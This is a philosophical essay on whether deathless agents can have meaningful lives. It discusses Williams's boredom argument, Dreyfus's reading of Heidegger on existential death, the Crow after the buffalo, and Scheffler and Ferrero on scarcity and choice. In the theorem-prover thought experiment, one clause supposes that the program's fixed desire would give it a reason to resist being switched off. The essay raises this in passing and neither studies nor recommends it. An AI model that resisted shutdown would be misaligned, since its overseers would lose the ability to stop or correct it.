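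*Should I Choose to Never Die?* argues for caution about choosing immortality irreversibly. Beglin uses this irreversibility to explain Williams's demand that boredom be "unthinkable" in eternity, which Fischer had found puzzling. Someone who finds murder unthinkable would not seriously consider it, even though she believes it is physically possible. Similarly, a person should give up her mortality only if she cannot seriously imagine becoming bored, because otherwise she risks a miserable existence with no way out. Decades earlier, Hunter Steele had objected that a reasonably happy man would gladly accept an eternity in which he was bored no more often than he is now. Beglin can agree, since he is concerned with an offer that lacks this guarantee.

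Like Gorman, Beglin does not say that boredom is inevitable. A person might care deeply about each of a thousand successive relationships while it lasted, though none defined her life as a whole. Or she might devote herself for ever to something that can never be completed, such as promoting justice. He doubts that such a life would satisfy most people. Someone who lives for her family wants to be with those particular people, and unless they were immortal too, an eternal commitment to being a good matriarch would outlast them all.

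### A theorem-prover that never tires

The replies so far treat the tendency to boredom as something people find in themselves, but the designer of an artificial agent could choose how prone it is to boredom. If the diner were artificial, its designer could set that permanent loss of one part in 100,000 to zero.

Suppose that engineers build a program whose one fixed aim, in whatever sense the argument requires, is to prove theorems of arithmetic, and that it has no tendency to tire of them. It will never run out of theorems. Most are dull (1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on), but there are infinitely many hard ones too. Logicians showed in the 1930s that no procedure can tell, for every statement of arithmetic, whether it follows from the standard axioms. It follows that nobody can calculate, from the length of a theorem, an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. However long the program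 works, there will be relatively short theorems whose proofs are all longer than any it has found.

So the program seems free of Williams's problem, since its interest does not fade and its subject does not run out. The engineers took nothing away from it, so it also differs from Williams's immortal who stays content only because he has lost his awareness of other possibilities.

Williams's suspicion of contentment has more force if the program works by listing every possible string of symbols in order of length and checking whether each one is a proof. Given enough time and storage, it would reach every theorem. But its procedure would never change, and it would process a result that mathematicians had sought for centuries in the same way as 1 + 2 = 3. It would never be bored, because it would register nothing about a theorem except that it was one. "Poverty of relation" seems a fair description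 of this, and the program's steady enthusiasm would be no evidence against that description.

Williams says that Elina's life "froze up". Such a program resembles her in one respect, since nothing that happens to it changes what it is like. But Elina froze because her categorical desires died, while the program's only desire, to prove the next theorem, is as strong as ever and would give it a reason to resist being switched off. Burley mentions two animals that raise a similar question. Geoffrey Scarre suggests that an immortal sheep might never get bored, and Christine Overall imagines a dog that could be happy to wake up to breakfast and a walk for all eternity. Scarre thinks a being that could withstand immortality would have to be either godlike or much duller than we are, but even if he is right about the dullness, the dog isn't frozen as Elina was.

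The listing program has no preference among theorems, so it can't matter to the program which one it proves next, much as singing and silence were the same to Elina. Suppose the engineers build a second program with the same general aim, but this one prefers theorems that connect distant parts of mathematics and uses each result to decide what to try next. When it chooses between two conjectures, it has something at stake. If it will eventually get to both, the order may matter less, but that is a worry about unlimited time, not boredom. Like Gorman's painter, it can keep raising its standard. What it has proved affects it, and it has a recognisable taste, which is most of what Williams meant by a character.

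The second program would probably need a little boredom too. Without some tendency to give up on an approach that keeps failing, it might spend eternity on a hopeless one. Its designers could limit that tendency so that the program abandoned the approach but kept its aim. This fits Williams's idea that boredom can be a kind of perception, since the program would be detecting something true about its own work. It also shows that an agent can find one thing stale without finding everything stale.

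On Mitchell-Yellin's account, the program is unusually secure because mathematics, which it values, cannot disappear as a patient or a pyramid can. He imagines an oracle who assures the owner of a watch that it will be safe forever, and allows that the owner might then have no further reason to live for the watch's sake. Mathematics is just as safe, so the program cannot be living to protect it, and its reasons to go on must all come from what it has yet to find out.

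Either program would face a limit unrelated to its character. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can write down statements only up to a certain length, and there are finitely many of those. Eventually it will have proved every theorem it can hold, or it will be reproving ones it has forgotten. This would take an enormous amount of time, because a machine with one gigabyte of memory has a number of possible states about 2.4 billion digits long. But an endless life would outlast it, unless the machine could keep adding storage. An agent that wanted new theorems and knew how small its memory was would then suspect, like Gorman's astute immortal, that it had done all this before, while an agent that only wanted to be proving something wouldn't care.

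Williams has identified a risk for people, but nobody can say how large it is, because the evidence comes from lives of about a century at most. The risk is serious for anyone offered an immortality she could never give up. His argument does not extend to every agent with a character, however. Having a character means that some things matter more to an agent than others, and the second program meets that condition without running short of things to want. An agent with a finite set of interests still faces this risk if it can tell when it has exhausted them, but a designer could avoid building such an agent.

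## Heidegger on death and Dreyfus's reading of it

Williams worried about a person who outlives her interests. A person can also go on caring about something that has stopped making sense. Dreyfus came to believe that Heidegger meant this second kind of loss by "death" in *Being and Time*. If so, a person can live through death in this sense, and an agent does not have to be mortal to face it.

Many scholars reject this reading. Dreyfus himself held a different one in 1991, and he explained in his foreword to Carol White's posthumous *Time and Death* (2005) why he gave it up.

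### Perishing, demise and death

Heidegger's main question was how things can make sense to anyone at all. A carpenter immediately sees a hammer, rather than a lump of metal on a stick whose use she must work out, because there are nails and boards around her and because she is a carpenter. Heidegger calls this network of equipment, practices and roles a world. He uses *Dasein*, the ordinary German word for existence, for the kind of being that people have, since people live in a world and care who they are in it.

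A chair remains a chair without doing anything, but a teacher, as Thomson (2024) explains in *Death and Demise in Being and Time*, is a teacher only by continuing to prepare classes, meet students and answer their emails. Heidegger calls such roles possibilities, by which he means things a person is engaged in being, rather than things that might happen to her. To exist, in his vocabulary, is to press ahead into some role, so existence becomes impossible when she can no longer press ahead into any. When he describes death as "the possibility of the impossibility of any existence at all", he means this condition, not the chance that her heart will stop.

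Heidegger separates death in his sense from two more familiar endings, perishing and demise. An organism, such as a tree, perishes when its physical functions stop. Human bodies perish too, but people experience that ending in terms of their own lives, and Heidegger calls this demise. A dying woman finds that she can't sit up in bed and understands that her life is over; she does not feel the capillaries in her lungs failing to oxygenate her blood. On Thomson's strict usage, someone who dies in a dreamless sleep perishes without demise. Dreyfus uses the word more simply, for the event that ends a human life, and this report uses his sense.

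Several remarks in *Being and Time* suggest that death is different from demise, the event that ends a person's life. Heidegger calls death a way of being that people take on from the moment they exist, and he quotes an old saying that as soon as a human being comes to life, he is old enough to die. He also denies that people die only, or first of all, in their demise. Part of his project was to explain how a person could grasp her own existence as a whole. Demise can't help with that because, as Epicurus argued, she is no longer there once it arrives. Heidegger therefore needed a death that people can survive, and a person can survive the collapse of her world.

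Thomson illustrates this state with the example of a pet owner who may still go to fill the food bowl after the pet dies. The owner's habit and concern remain, but the pet they served is gone. In what commentators call existential death, everything a person was doing with her life loses its purpose in this way. She can still tell an alarm clock from a coffee machine, but neither prompts her to act, because she has nothing to get up for.

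This differs from Elina Makropulos's condition. Opera still made sense to her and her audience, and she could still sing it, but she no longer cared to. The person whose world has collapsed wants badly to return to it but can't.

### Anxiety and forerunning resoluteness

Heidegger thinks people first meet this possibility in anxiety. In anxiety a person feels that she is not at home in her life, and none of the things she could do matters more to her than any other. On Thomson's account, this feeling reflects the fact that nothing in a person's make-up settles what she should do with her life. This may paralyse someone who had assumed she was doing the right thing because it was what people in her position do.

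People mostly avoid facing death. They keep busy, and they agree that everyone dies some day without applying this to themselves or to the present. Heidegger says that this turns anxiety into fear of a distant event. Someone can therefore worry about their demise for decades and make a will while still evading death. Heidegger uses "being-toward-death" for living in relation to existential death, whether by facing it or by evading it.

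Thomson adds that fear of demise is really a misplaced fear of existential death. He suggests that people are frightened by the thought of still being there after their world has gone, which demise cannot bring about. He reports hearing several times that terminally ill patients lose much of their fear when hospice workers guide them in imagining their own demise, and he calls this very strong evidence. It seems weaker than that, because the reports are second-hand and people often grow less afraid of something by rehearsing it, whatever the fear was about. Heidegger conceded that his account makes a "fantastically unreasonable demand" on readers, since they have to undergo existential death to check his description of it.

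Heidegger's alternative to evasion is forerunning resoluteness. Forerunning means letting the possibility of collapse bear on how one lives now, instead of just waiting for it to happen. Resoluteness means taking up a commitment as one's own, knowing that nothing guarantees it. Neither requires grim determination. Thomson points out that Heidegger later hyphenated the German word for resoluteness so that it reads as "un-closedness", because a resolute person stays responsive to what her situation turns out to require. Dreyfus stresses that, for Heidegger, she is always anxious without her world falling apart, and that an "unshakable joy" goes with this anxiety.

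### Readings that Dreyfus rejected

Dreyfus's foreword to White's book sorts the main interpretations of Heidegger on death into eight kinds, in order of increasing plausibility. The simplest is that death is a future event at which a human being ceases to exist. Jean-Paul Sartre read Heidegger this way early on, and took the point to be that people hide from the event to avoid facing the absurdity of life. Dreyfus thinks Sartre mistook Heidegger's description of the everyday view of death for Heidegger's own view. He admits that Heidegger invites the mistake by not making clear where the description stops.

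Charles Guignon and Michael Zimmerman accept that Heidegger calls death a way of living, but take him to mean a way of living with one's coming demise. On their reading, someone who faces the fact that she will die stops drifting, and her life gains seriousness and the unity of a story with a beginning, a middle and an end. This interpretation comes closest to the popular idea that death gives life meaning. It is also the least favorable to deathless agents, because their stories have no end.

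Dreyfus rejects this view partly because of an objection from Taylor Carman, another Heidegger scholar. Carman argues that a biographer can find a shape in a finished life, but the person living it is too involved to see it as a span with two ends. Dreyfus adds that a story uniting a whole life would need an identity that lasted the whole life, and on Heidegger's view nobody can be sure of having one. These are good reasons to think that Heidegger did not hold the view, but they do not show that it is false. A person might still be right to want an ending for her story.

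William Blattner separated death from demise, the stopping of a life. He argues that Dasein is the ability to be someone, so its end must be an inability. He identifies death with an attack of anxiety so complete that a person can't cope with anything, and being-toward-death with readiness for such an attack. Dreyfus agrees that the attack has roughly the right structure, but doubts that anyone could live in readiness for it, since it comes suddenly and for no reason. The nearest thing he can imagine is the life of someone with epilepsy who is resigned to having breakdowns and collecting his wits afterwards. When a way of living fails, by contrast, there are reasons, and a person can be alert to them.

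Carman proposed in a 2003 book that death is the constant closing down of possibilities. Each choice shuts off others, so people are dying all the time. If so, Ferrero's argument that an agent who takes one branch permanently loses the rest would mean that an immortal dies in this sense as often as anybody. Dreyfus finds the proposal very implausible because possibilities open up as well as close. A man who marries closes off all the other marriages he might have made, but if his commitment is wholehearted, he regards their loss as trivial compared with a marriage worth living for. He also makes the choice in a world that carries on as before, whereas Heidegger writes of the impossibility of any existence at all. Dreyfus also notes that Heidegger mentions choices excluding other choices in his discussion of guilt and never in the chapter on death.

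Carman revised his view in a chapter for McManus's collection *Heidegger, Authenticity and the Self* (2015). He now says that the closing down is total, as Blattner held, and that it is always going on, as he himself had held. To explain this, he compares "things fall apart" with sentences like "birds fly", which are true despite exceptions. Projects tend to come undone with time and fatigue, although there is no law that every one of them must. Human lives are like soap bubbles in this respect, and Carman thinks their proneness to collapse makes them precious. Without it, he says, life would be empty in much the way Williams thought a merely interminable life would be.

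Carman's comparison with Williams links the endlessness of a life with the security of its projects, but an endless life can still consist of projects that fall apart, as Elina's love affairs did whenever the man aged and died. If fragility makes a life precious, then an endless life of fragile projects would be precious too. Carman's word "merely" allows for this, and his argument applies only to an immortal whose projects are as safe as she is.

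Dreyfus set out his earlier view in *Being-in-the-World* (1991), his influential commentary on Heidegger, where he argued that death is the fact that nobody's identity is ever settled. He had in mind the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, who described people with a commitment that defined them for their whole lives, and he took Heidegger to deny that anyone could have such a commitment. On this reading, anxiety reveals that a person has no possibilities of her own and can never acquire any. All she can do is accept this with a sort of heroic resignation.

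Carman complained that this was too pessimistic, and in 2005 Dreyfus called the criticism "absolutely right". He still held that people must always be ready to give up the commitments that define them, but he now thought he had been wrong to treat this as a defect in the human condition, since it looks like one only to somebody who wants absolute certainty. In the foreword he argues that this vulnerability gives people a reason to look after their commitments. People who believed that marriage was divinely created and safe in heaven could honour it but could do nothing to preserve it, so only people who know that it could cease to make sense have any reason to work at preserving or changing it.

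### Haugeland, White and the end of a world

Two interpretations seemed to Dreyfus to account for this positive side of death. One came from the philosopher John Haugeland, also known for remarking that the trouble with computers is that they don't give a damn. Haugeland modeled his interpretation on Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions. Scientists work within a framework that determines what there is to study and what counts as a result. When results don't fit, scientists are usually right to persist, because more work or better instruments eventually resolve most such anomalies. Occasionally the anomalies pile up until the framework no longer makes sense, and scientists have to give it up, although everything they know how to do belongs to it.

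Haugeland thinks a person can live her whole life in this way, with everything at stake. She works hard to make her marriage or vocation succeed and treats difficulties as things to overcome, but she is also open to discovering that either has become unlivable. As Dreyfus reports him saying, a resolute person sticks with her identity "without getting stuck with it". Someone fails at this if she walks out at the first quarrel, because she never staked anything, or if she cannot let go of a marriage that ended years ago, because she is refusing to face its death. Haugeland's version also resolves the difficulty Dreyfus found in Blattner's, because a person can pay attention every day to what isn't working.

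White applies the same structure to cultures. In her view, "Dasein" refers to the way of being that people share, not to individual people, and what dies is a culture's understanding of what there is and what is worth doing. Dreyfus illustrates this with heroes and saints. A saint could not have existed in ancient Greece, where he would have looked like a weak man who let others walk over him. A Greek hero in the Middle Ages would have been a proud sinner. An understanding of this kind dies because people can no longer live by it, not because an argument has refuted it.

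The next understanding grows from practices already present at the edges of the old culture. The printing press and Luther, for example, had started to move Europe towards individualism before Descartes made it central. White still gives a role to individuals who work to keep their culture's way of making sense of things alive, but are willing to let it go when marginal practices show that another is coming.

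*Radical Hope* (2006), by the American philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear, describes a case that fits both accounts. Dreyfus later published comments on the book. Plenty Coups was the last great chief of the Crow, a people of the northern Plains who lived by hunting buffalo and fought the Sioux and other neighbours for territory. A Crow warrior won honour by counting coups, for instance by striking an armed enemy with a stick before harming him. A warrior who planted his coup-stick in the ground marked a point from which he would not retreat. In the 1880s the Crow moved onto a reservation. The buffalo had gone, and the United States government had forbidden war between tribes. Plenty Coups told his life story to a white friend in the late 1920s but refused to say much about the years after the buffalo, saying "After this nothing happened".

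Many things did happen to him after that. He farmed, went to Washington to defend Crow land, and lived until 1932. Lear considers the obvious explanation, that the old man was describing depression, but proposes another. Among the Crow, an event had counted as something happening because of its place in a life of hunting and war. Once that life ended, nobody could count coups, however brave he was. A man could still plant a stick in the ground, but that no longer counted as doing what his father had done. Women's work changed too, since cooking a meal had been part of preparing the men for hunting or battle. Pretty Shield, a Crow medicine woman, said that she was trying to live a life she did not understand.

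The collapse of the Crow way of life is close to what Heidegger means by death, if Dreyfus is right. The Crow still had desires, unlike Elina, and many of them had not met their demise. They kept their skills and courage but lost the world in which these mattered. In Haugeland's terms, Plenty Coups's identity as a warrior died, while in White's, the Crow understanding of what there is died. Dreyfus held that we don't have to choose between the two, because both are instances of one structure, in which facing death means working to preserve a way of living while staying open to its collapse.

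What happened next also fits Dreyfus's reading. As a boy, Plenty Coups had a dream that the elders took as a warning that the buffalo would disappear. In it, a storm blew down every tree in a forest except the one where the chickadee lived, a bird the Crow admired for listening to and learning from others. Lear argues that Plenty Coups drew on this dream to find a new way of being a Crow, though he couldn't have said at the time what it would be. In Dreyfus's terms, he made a marginal virtue central. But the details fit less neatly. Disease, the slaughter of the buffalo and a stronger power destroyed the old way of life, rather than anomalies within it, and "openness to change" might be the wrong term for what people do when they have little choice.

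### Whether Heidegger meant this

Thomson (2007), in *On the Advantages and Disadvantages of Reading Heidegger Backwards*, argues that White reads the later Heidegger into *Being and Time*. When the book appeared in 1927, Heidegger was still looking for a single meaning of being that would hold for every period. He did not arrive at the idea that being has a history until the following decade, and that idea is hard to reconcile with his earlier search. *Being and Time* can therefore hardly have been about the death of historical epochs. White could reply that Heidegger later interpreted the book in her way. Thomson answers that Heidegger hated to admit mistakes and often reinterpreted his earlier work to fit his later views.

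Heidegger's text also supports Thomson, since it says that death is certain for everybody, whereas on White's reading death is extremely rare, because only the few people who bring in a new understanding of being ever face it fully. White accepts this, and says that telling people to be authentic makes about as much sense as telling them to be another Plato or Nietzsche. Thomson thinks this standard is much too high, since many people live through the collapse of their own world and then find a way back into the one they share with others. He still values White's book as a guide to Heidegger's later thought.

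His objection is weaker against Haugeland, who finds the structure in individual lives, but in his later work Thomson argues that both Haugeland and White separate death too sharply from demise. If death has nothing to do with dying, it is unclear why Heidegger chose the word. Thomson answers that Heidegger took the outline of his account from demise and filled it in differently. For instance, just as nobody can demise in someone else's place, nobody can decide for another person what to live for.

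Most readers hold that Heidegger meant by death roughly what everyone means. Piotr Hoffman once told Thomson that black cannot mean white, and death cannot mean something you can live through. This is a fair complaint about Heidegger's choice of word, but as an argument about *Being and Time* it has to account for the passages where he explicitly distinguishes death from demise.

Dreyfus came to think that *Being and Time* contains two accounts in tension. One describes the collapse of identities and worlds in general, with demise as a single instance, and the other describes the peculiar finality of demise. Identities and worlds can always collapse, but a lucky individual might never lose hers. Demise is inevitable and, as far as anyone can tell, leaves nobody to start again. Dreyfus suspects that in 1927 Heidegger took the individual's final death as the model case, and only later replaced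 it with the death of cultures. He also notes that Heidegger, though he wrote a lot about death, had nothing positive to say about how to live with the knowledge that one will be annihilated.

### What a deathless agent would need

On the readings Dreyfus preferred, demise and death can each occur without the other. Suppose that the carer who cannot die works on until her district gives up home care. The sick now go to a hospital in the city, and families no longer expect night visits. She knows the farm tracks and how to talk to frightened patients in their homes, but this knowledge no longer has a use. If being a carer was her identity, she is facing death in Heidegger's sense. A mortal colleague who did the rounds for the wages, and never asked himself whether they were worth doing, may reach his demise without ever having faced death in this sense.

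A longer life, if anything, makes existential death more likely. Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that a person's way of living will stop making sense. Over a forty-year career, the chance of this happening is about one in three. Over a thousand years, it would happen about ten times on average, and the chance of avoiding it altogether would be about 1 in 23,000. The 1 per cent figure is invented, but a smaller one would only delay the result. Heidegger's claim that death is certain is hard to reconcile with existential death for mortals, but it would be very nearly true of an ageless being.

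An indestructible agent would also be worse off than a mortal in one respect. A person whose world has collapsed still wants a life but cannot find one. Death ends this condition for a mortal within decades, but an indestructible agent could escape it only by finding a new identity.

An agent therefore needs an identity that it has staked itself on and that can fail. Each condition excludes some agents. If the designers of the theorem-prover fixed its aim for good, nothing could ever lead it to conclude that proving theorems had stopped making sense. In Haugeland's phrase, it is stuck with its identity. The designers could change this without shortening the program's life if they knew how to build an agent that holds to its deepest commitments and also recognises when they have failed, but that is much harder than building a program that stops running.

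Restoring an agent from a saved copy doesn't protect its identity if its world keeps changing. If an operator had been able to return Plenty Coups to his state of 1870, he would have woken as a young warrior on a reservation and gone through the collapse again, without whatever he had learned the first time. His identity would be safe only if the operator controlled his surroundings too. A simulated Crow warrior in a simulated Montana, where someone replaces the buffalo whenever they run low, could plant his coup-stick every summer forever. He would be deathless in Heidegger's sense, unlike Homer's gods, whom people can stop worshipping.

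An immortal's knowledge that she will outlive a commitment need not stop her from staking everything on it. Mortals mostly expect to survive a divorce or the closing of a trade, and they still stake themselves on a marriage or a trade. One could object that an immortal always holds something in reserve because she will probably become someone else in time, and Beglin's worry that each commitment becomes a smaller part of a longer life supports this objection. But what matters is whether a person can see, from inside her present life, another that she would count as her own. Plenty Coups couldn't, although he had nearly fifty years to live. An immortal who had been through several collapses might come to trust that something always turns up. That trust could make her commitments shallower, or it could make her braver about them, and Heidegger's account doesn't settle which.

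The deathless agent would still lack the final ending that Dreyfus thought distinctive, but it might not lack anything that choices need. If Dreyfus is right that Heidegger had no advice about living with that ending, then Heidegger did not show how it makes choices matter, and the argument of *Being and Time* does not support the claim that they matter only to mortals. Someone who sides with Hoffman can insist that Heidegger was writing about mortality, but would then have to explain how mortality makes choices matter.

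It is also unclear whether every kind of significance requires an identity that can fail. Dreyfus's marriage example shows that nobody can work to preserve a thing that is perfectly safe, but preserving is only one way of caring. The simulated warrior can't fight to save the Crow way of life, and doesn't need to. He can still choose whether to charge an armed enemy or stay beside a wounded friend, and the choice may matter a great deal to him. On Heidegger's view, he would not understand that his way of living is one among others and has no basis beyond the people who keep it up. But by Heidegger's own account, most mortals lack that understanding most of the time, and their choices still matter to them.

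## Limited time and the cost of choosing

Anyone who thinks mortality makes choices matter needs to explain how. In *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, the third lecture in *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler argues that people come to value things because they don't have time for everything. He thinks it reasonable to fear death and has some sympathy with Williams's view that death gives life its meaning, but his explanation does not depend on boredom.

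### From scarce time to values

Scheffler writes that limited time lies behind every human decision and forces people to set priorities. To do that, they need some idea of which things are worth doing and caring about, and this idea guides their lives. Without the limits, nothing would force anyone to form it. Danaher, in his essay for the IEET, makes the point using opportunity cost, which is whatever one gives up by making a choice. He argues that every choice has an opportunity cost, and that this makes decisions urgent. An immortal would always have a second chance, so she would give up nothing.

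The argument depends on the claims that valuing things requires ranking them and that ranking them requires time to be short. In the book, Scheffler calls mortality a condition of being "guided not just by our values, but by any value at all". He is more cautious when speaking to Marshall in *Death, Afterlife, Justice and Value*, where he says that much of the pressure to form values comes from people's awareness that their time is scarce, and that we have little or no idea what, if anything, would matter to immortal beings. There could be other sources of pressure, and a being might acquire values without any pressure, for instance because its designers gave them to it.

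It isn't obvious that valuing requires ranking, even on Scheffler's own account. In his lectures *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) describes valuing as a cluster of attitudes. Someone who values a thing believes that it is valuable, is liable to feel various emotions about it, feels that these emotions are deserved, and treats certain facts about it as reasons to act. This description doesn't include comparison. A mother can have all these attitudes towards each of her two children without ever asking which matters more.

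Scheffler could reply that reasons that never compete give hardly any guidance. If a person can eventually do everything she has any reason to do, she never finds out which things she would give up for others, and perhaps she only likes things without valuing them. This is partly right, because people often learn what they value by having to choose. But learning what one values isn't the same as coming to value it, and a mother who never has to choose between her children still has reasons to feed them both.

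### Three projects and one year

A simple example shows when limited time forces someone to rank her projects. The carer has three projects, each of which takes a year. Opening the night clinic is worth 10 to her, training a successor is worth 6, and writing a guide to the district's farm tracks is worth 3. If she has one year to live, she can finish only one, so she loses 4 by choosing the training over the clinic. If she has endless time and doesn't mind waiting, she will finish all three. The total is 19 in any order, so she loses nothing by starting with the guide.

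So far, this supports Scheffler, even for an immortal whose projects never run out. If two new projects turn up every year and she finishes one a year, always taking the oldest, she will finish the hundredth in year 100, though it turned up in year 50. Her queue grows forever, but as long as projects can wait, she will eventually get to each one and never has to drop any.

But the carer needs only three years, not endless time, to avoid the loss, since a woman who dies at the end of the third year also gets 19 in any order. Temporal scarcity means having less time than one's worthwhile projects would take, so it depends on both the projects and the length of the life.

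A deathless agent can also have reasons to rank her options, such as impatience. Economists model impatience by discounting, which means multiplying the weight of a reward by a fixed factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9 a year, the best order for the carer is the clinic, then the training, then the guide, which gives 10 + 5.4 + 2.43 = 17.83. The reverse order gives 3 + 5.4 + 8.1 = 16.5, which is 1.33 less. The difference shrinks as she becomes more patient, and with a factor of 0.99 it is about 0.14.

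The other reason is that some projects can't be postponed. If the only suitable building is for sale this year and never again, a carer who starts with the training loses the clinic and ends up with 9 instead of 19.

| The carer's situation | Her poor choice | Best total | Total she gets | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year to live | Training instead of the clinic | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Three years to live, no discounting | Guide first | 19 | 19 | 0 |
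| Endless time, no discounting | Guide first | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| Endless time, discount factor 0.9 | Guide, then training, then clinic | 17.83 | 16.5 | 1.33 |
| Endless time, clinic possible only in year one | Training first | 19 | 9 | 10 |

The same mistake is worse for the deathless carer than for the woman with a year to live. A mortal who wrongly chooses the training at least gets something she would otherwise have missed. The deathless carer would have trained her successor anyway, so nothing makes up for missing the clinic unless she finds other work to fill the spare year.

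A finite loss can matter in an infinite life if we compare the running totals of the two possible lives year by year. Suppose that from the fourth year on the carer does routine work worth 6 a year, for ever. If she missed the chance to open the clinic, her total from the end of the third year is always 10 lower than it would have been. One might object that her total over the whole of her life is infinite, and her average per year is 6, whether or not she opened the clinic. Gorman's idea that a disastrous choice fades within the larger story of an endless life seems to rely on something like this average. But if the average were what counted, she could let every patient die for the first million years and lose nothing, so the year-by-year comparison makes more sense.

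### Scarcity without death

The philosopher Niko Kolodny wrote one of the replies in Scheffler's book. According to *Kolodny, Niko* (2014), a reader's notes on his chapter, he grants that valuing may need scarcity of some kind, but answers that things other than time can be scarce. For example, an immortal with one kidney to spare and two patients who need it has to choose between them, however long all three will live. Kolodny thinks Scheffler's arguments might show, at best, that immortals would not necessarily have human values.

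Kolodny also observes that people can keep wishing for a little more life without ever wishing for an endless one. Someone whose wish was granted every year would live for ever but always feel short of time. Scheffler says that both death and the knowledge of it shape people's lives, but the pressure to rank one's projects can come only from the knowledge. A mortal who wrongly believed herself deathless would not feel that pressure, even if she were going to die within days.

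Ferrero agrees with Kolodny but thinks that scarce time is only one result of something more general. An agent's life can be pictured as a path through all the states she could ever be in, which forks whenever she chooses. Sometimes she can go back to a path she didn't take, or find what it offered further along her own. If she can never do either, her choice has a permanent opportunity cost. Ferrero calls this condition structural scarcity. One lost path is enough to produce it, even if nobody would have wanted to take it.

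The opposite condition is structural abundance, in which an agent's options are interchangeable or always recur, she can make mistakes and delay without serious loss, and she has the time and ability to try everything in any order. The carer with three projects, endless years and no impatience meets these conditions. So does a mortal who dies only after she has gone through everything on offer. Ferrero writes that a finite life entails scarcity and concedes that mortality is probably enough to give choices their weight, but his example of this mortal contradicts both claims. The length of a life therefore affects what an agent gives up by choosing only through whether it leaves every option open.

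Ferrero accepts that endless abundance would be as bad as critics of immortality claim, but he denies that endless life has to be like that. With endless abundance, an agent would still have to do things in a sensible order, such as buying a building before moving beds into it, but nothing would be urgent and she could never miss anything. He adds that permanent separations don't require anyone to die. Astronomers expect the expansion of the universe to carry distant galaxies permanently out of each other's reach, so two immortal friends who settled in different ones might never meet again. They would give something up by leaving, however long they lived.

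The weakness of Ferrero's condition is that it is easy to meet. A child who picks one of two sweets may have lost the other for ever, but nobody thinks this is momentous. His account explains how a choice can involve a loss at all, while the size of the loss depends on the option given up. That explanation is enough to answer Scheffler, who argued that without limited time there would be no such losses to weigh.

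Ferrero considers two other reasons an agent might need an ending. The first, which some philosophers hold, is that a life must end to make sense as a story. He doubts that a life has to be a single story, and he denies that a story must stop to resolve. For example, a *perpetuum mobile*, a piece of music that could go on for ever, keeps resolving its harmonies. The second is that an agent must continually hold itself together and be capable of failing at this permanently. He allows that this may be true, but the agent would then need only to be at risk of ending, since it could keep succeeding.

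A related worry is that nobody could plan an endless life. Thomas Nagel, reviewing Scheffler's later book *One Life to Lead* (2025) in the London Review of Books, writes that people lead their lives over time, "shaping them as an extended whole". Ferrero thinks they do this only within a limited stretch of past and future. A woman of 50 may have outgrown the plans she had at 20 and feel no need to fit her present life to them, and she can foresee that her distant future will be strange to her too. This stretch moves forward with her and doesn't require her life to end. An immortal could therefore plan much as people do now, a few decades at a time.

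### Whether everything happens in the end

Structural scarcity could still end if, as the philosopher Aaron Smuts suggests, an immortal with fixed abilities would eventually have done everything she could do. Ferrero asks why her abilities should stay fixed, or why fixed abilities should rule out an endless project. He also notes that her choices would be real until she had done everything. He takes more seriously the idea that every opportunity must recur given endless time, but he complains that philosophers who rely on it simply assume what the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges says about immortals.

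Borges's *The Immortal* (1949) is the memoir of Marcus Flaminius Rufus, a Roman officer who drinks from a river that makes him immortal. On its banks he finds naked, silent men who live in holes and eat snakes, and he takes them for savages until one turns out to be Homer. The Immortals have given up acting because they believe that over an infinite time "all things happen to all men". In their view, every man will do good and evil, and so deserves every kindness and every betrayal. Cleverness and dullness cancel out, as heads and tails do in games of chance, and all acts are therefore just and unimportant. When one Immortal falls into a deep pit, he burns with thirst for seventy years before anyone throws him a rope.

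This argument goes wrong at its first step, because endless time does not guarantee that every possibility occurs. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on never ends and never repeats, but it contains no odd numbers. Nor was someone bound to compose the *Odyssey* eventually, as Homer's fellow Immortals think, because the chance of it could shrink too fast to add up to certainty, as an ageless being's risk of death can. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 in the first century and halves every century after, the chance that anyone ever composes the poem is at most 1 in 500. Some possibilities also exclude others, so not all things can happen to one man. He cannot, for example, both betray a friend and never have betrayed him.

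In *The Doctrine of Cycles*, Borges (1936) raised a similar difficulty for Friedrich Nietzsche's suggestion that everything that happens must happen again, endlessly. He argued that a universe with infinitely many parts has infinitely many possible arrangements, so none of them has to recur. He allowed that recurrence would still be possible, but put its probability at zero. Only a world with finitely many possible states, like the theorem-prover's fixed memory, has to repeat itself. Ferrero concludes that an endless history might go through every combination, repeat in a circle, or keep reaching new states while earlier options disappear. Infinite time alone doesn't determine which of these happens, and in the last case choosing one option would always mean losing others.

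Even if every sort of act does occur again and again, it doesn't follow that good and bad acts balance. As someone keeps tossing a fair coin, the proportion of heads approaches a half, but the gap between the number of heads and the number of tails tends to grow, averaging about 80 after 10,000 tosses and about 800 after a million. The two counts are sometimes equal, but they don't stay equal. Most people also aren't equally likely to act well or badly. Someone who acts kindly six times in ten will have done about 200,000 more kind acts than unkind ones after a million acts, and the surplus will keep growing.

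Ferrero points out that pain hurts when it happens, whatever the rest of a person's life holds. A rope would have shortened the seventy years of thirst for the man in the pit, but a kindness to him in some later century would not, even if it perfectly balanced his suffering.

Even Borges's Immortals don't quite believe their doctrine that all things happen to all men. They reason that if one river gives immortality, another must take it away, and they set out to find it. This is a much better argument than the one about good and evil, because the number of rivers is finite and an immortal who wanders the world will someday have drunk from them all. But it works only for those who travel. If all things happened to all men, the Immortals could have waited in their caves. Rufus finds the water on the coast of Eritrea in 1921, about a thousand years after they set out.

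### Always a reason to wait

A deathless agent can face real choices and still put them off forever. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin answered this worry by pointing out that some opportunities expire. The worry is harder to answer when no opportunity expires and waiting always improves the outcome slightly.

Suppose that the building is always for sale, and that every year of saving allows the carer to open a better clinic. Opening it in year *n* is worth *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 1/2 in the first year, 2/3 in the second and 3/4 in the third. Waiting one more year adds 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)), which is 1/6 at the end of the first year and only 1/132 at the end of the tenth, but never zero. If she has no last year, opening the clinic a year later is always better than opening it now. But if she always waits, she gets nothing, which is the worst possible result, even though she is right each year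 that one more year would be worth it.

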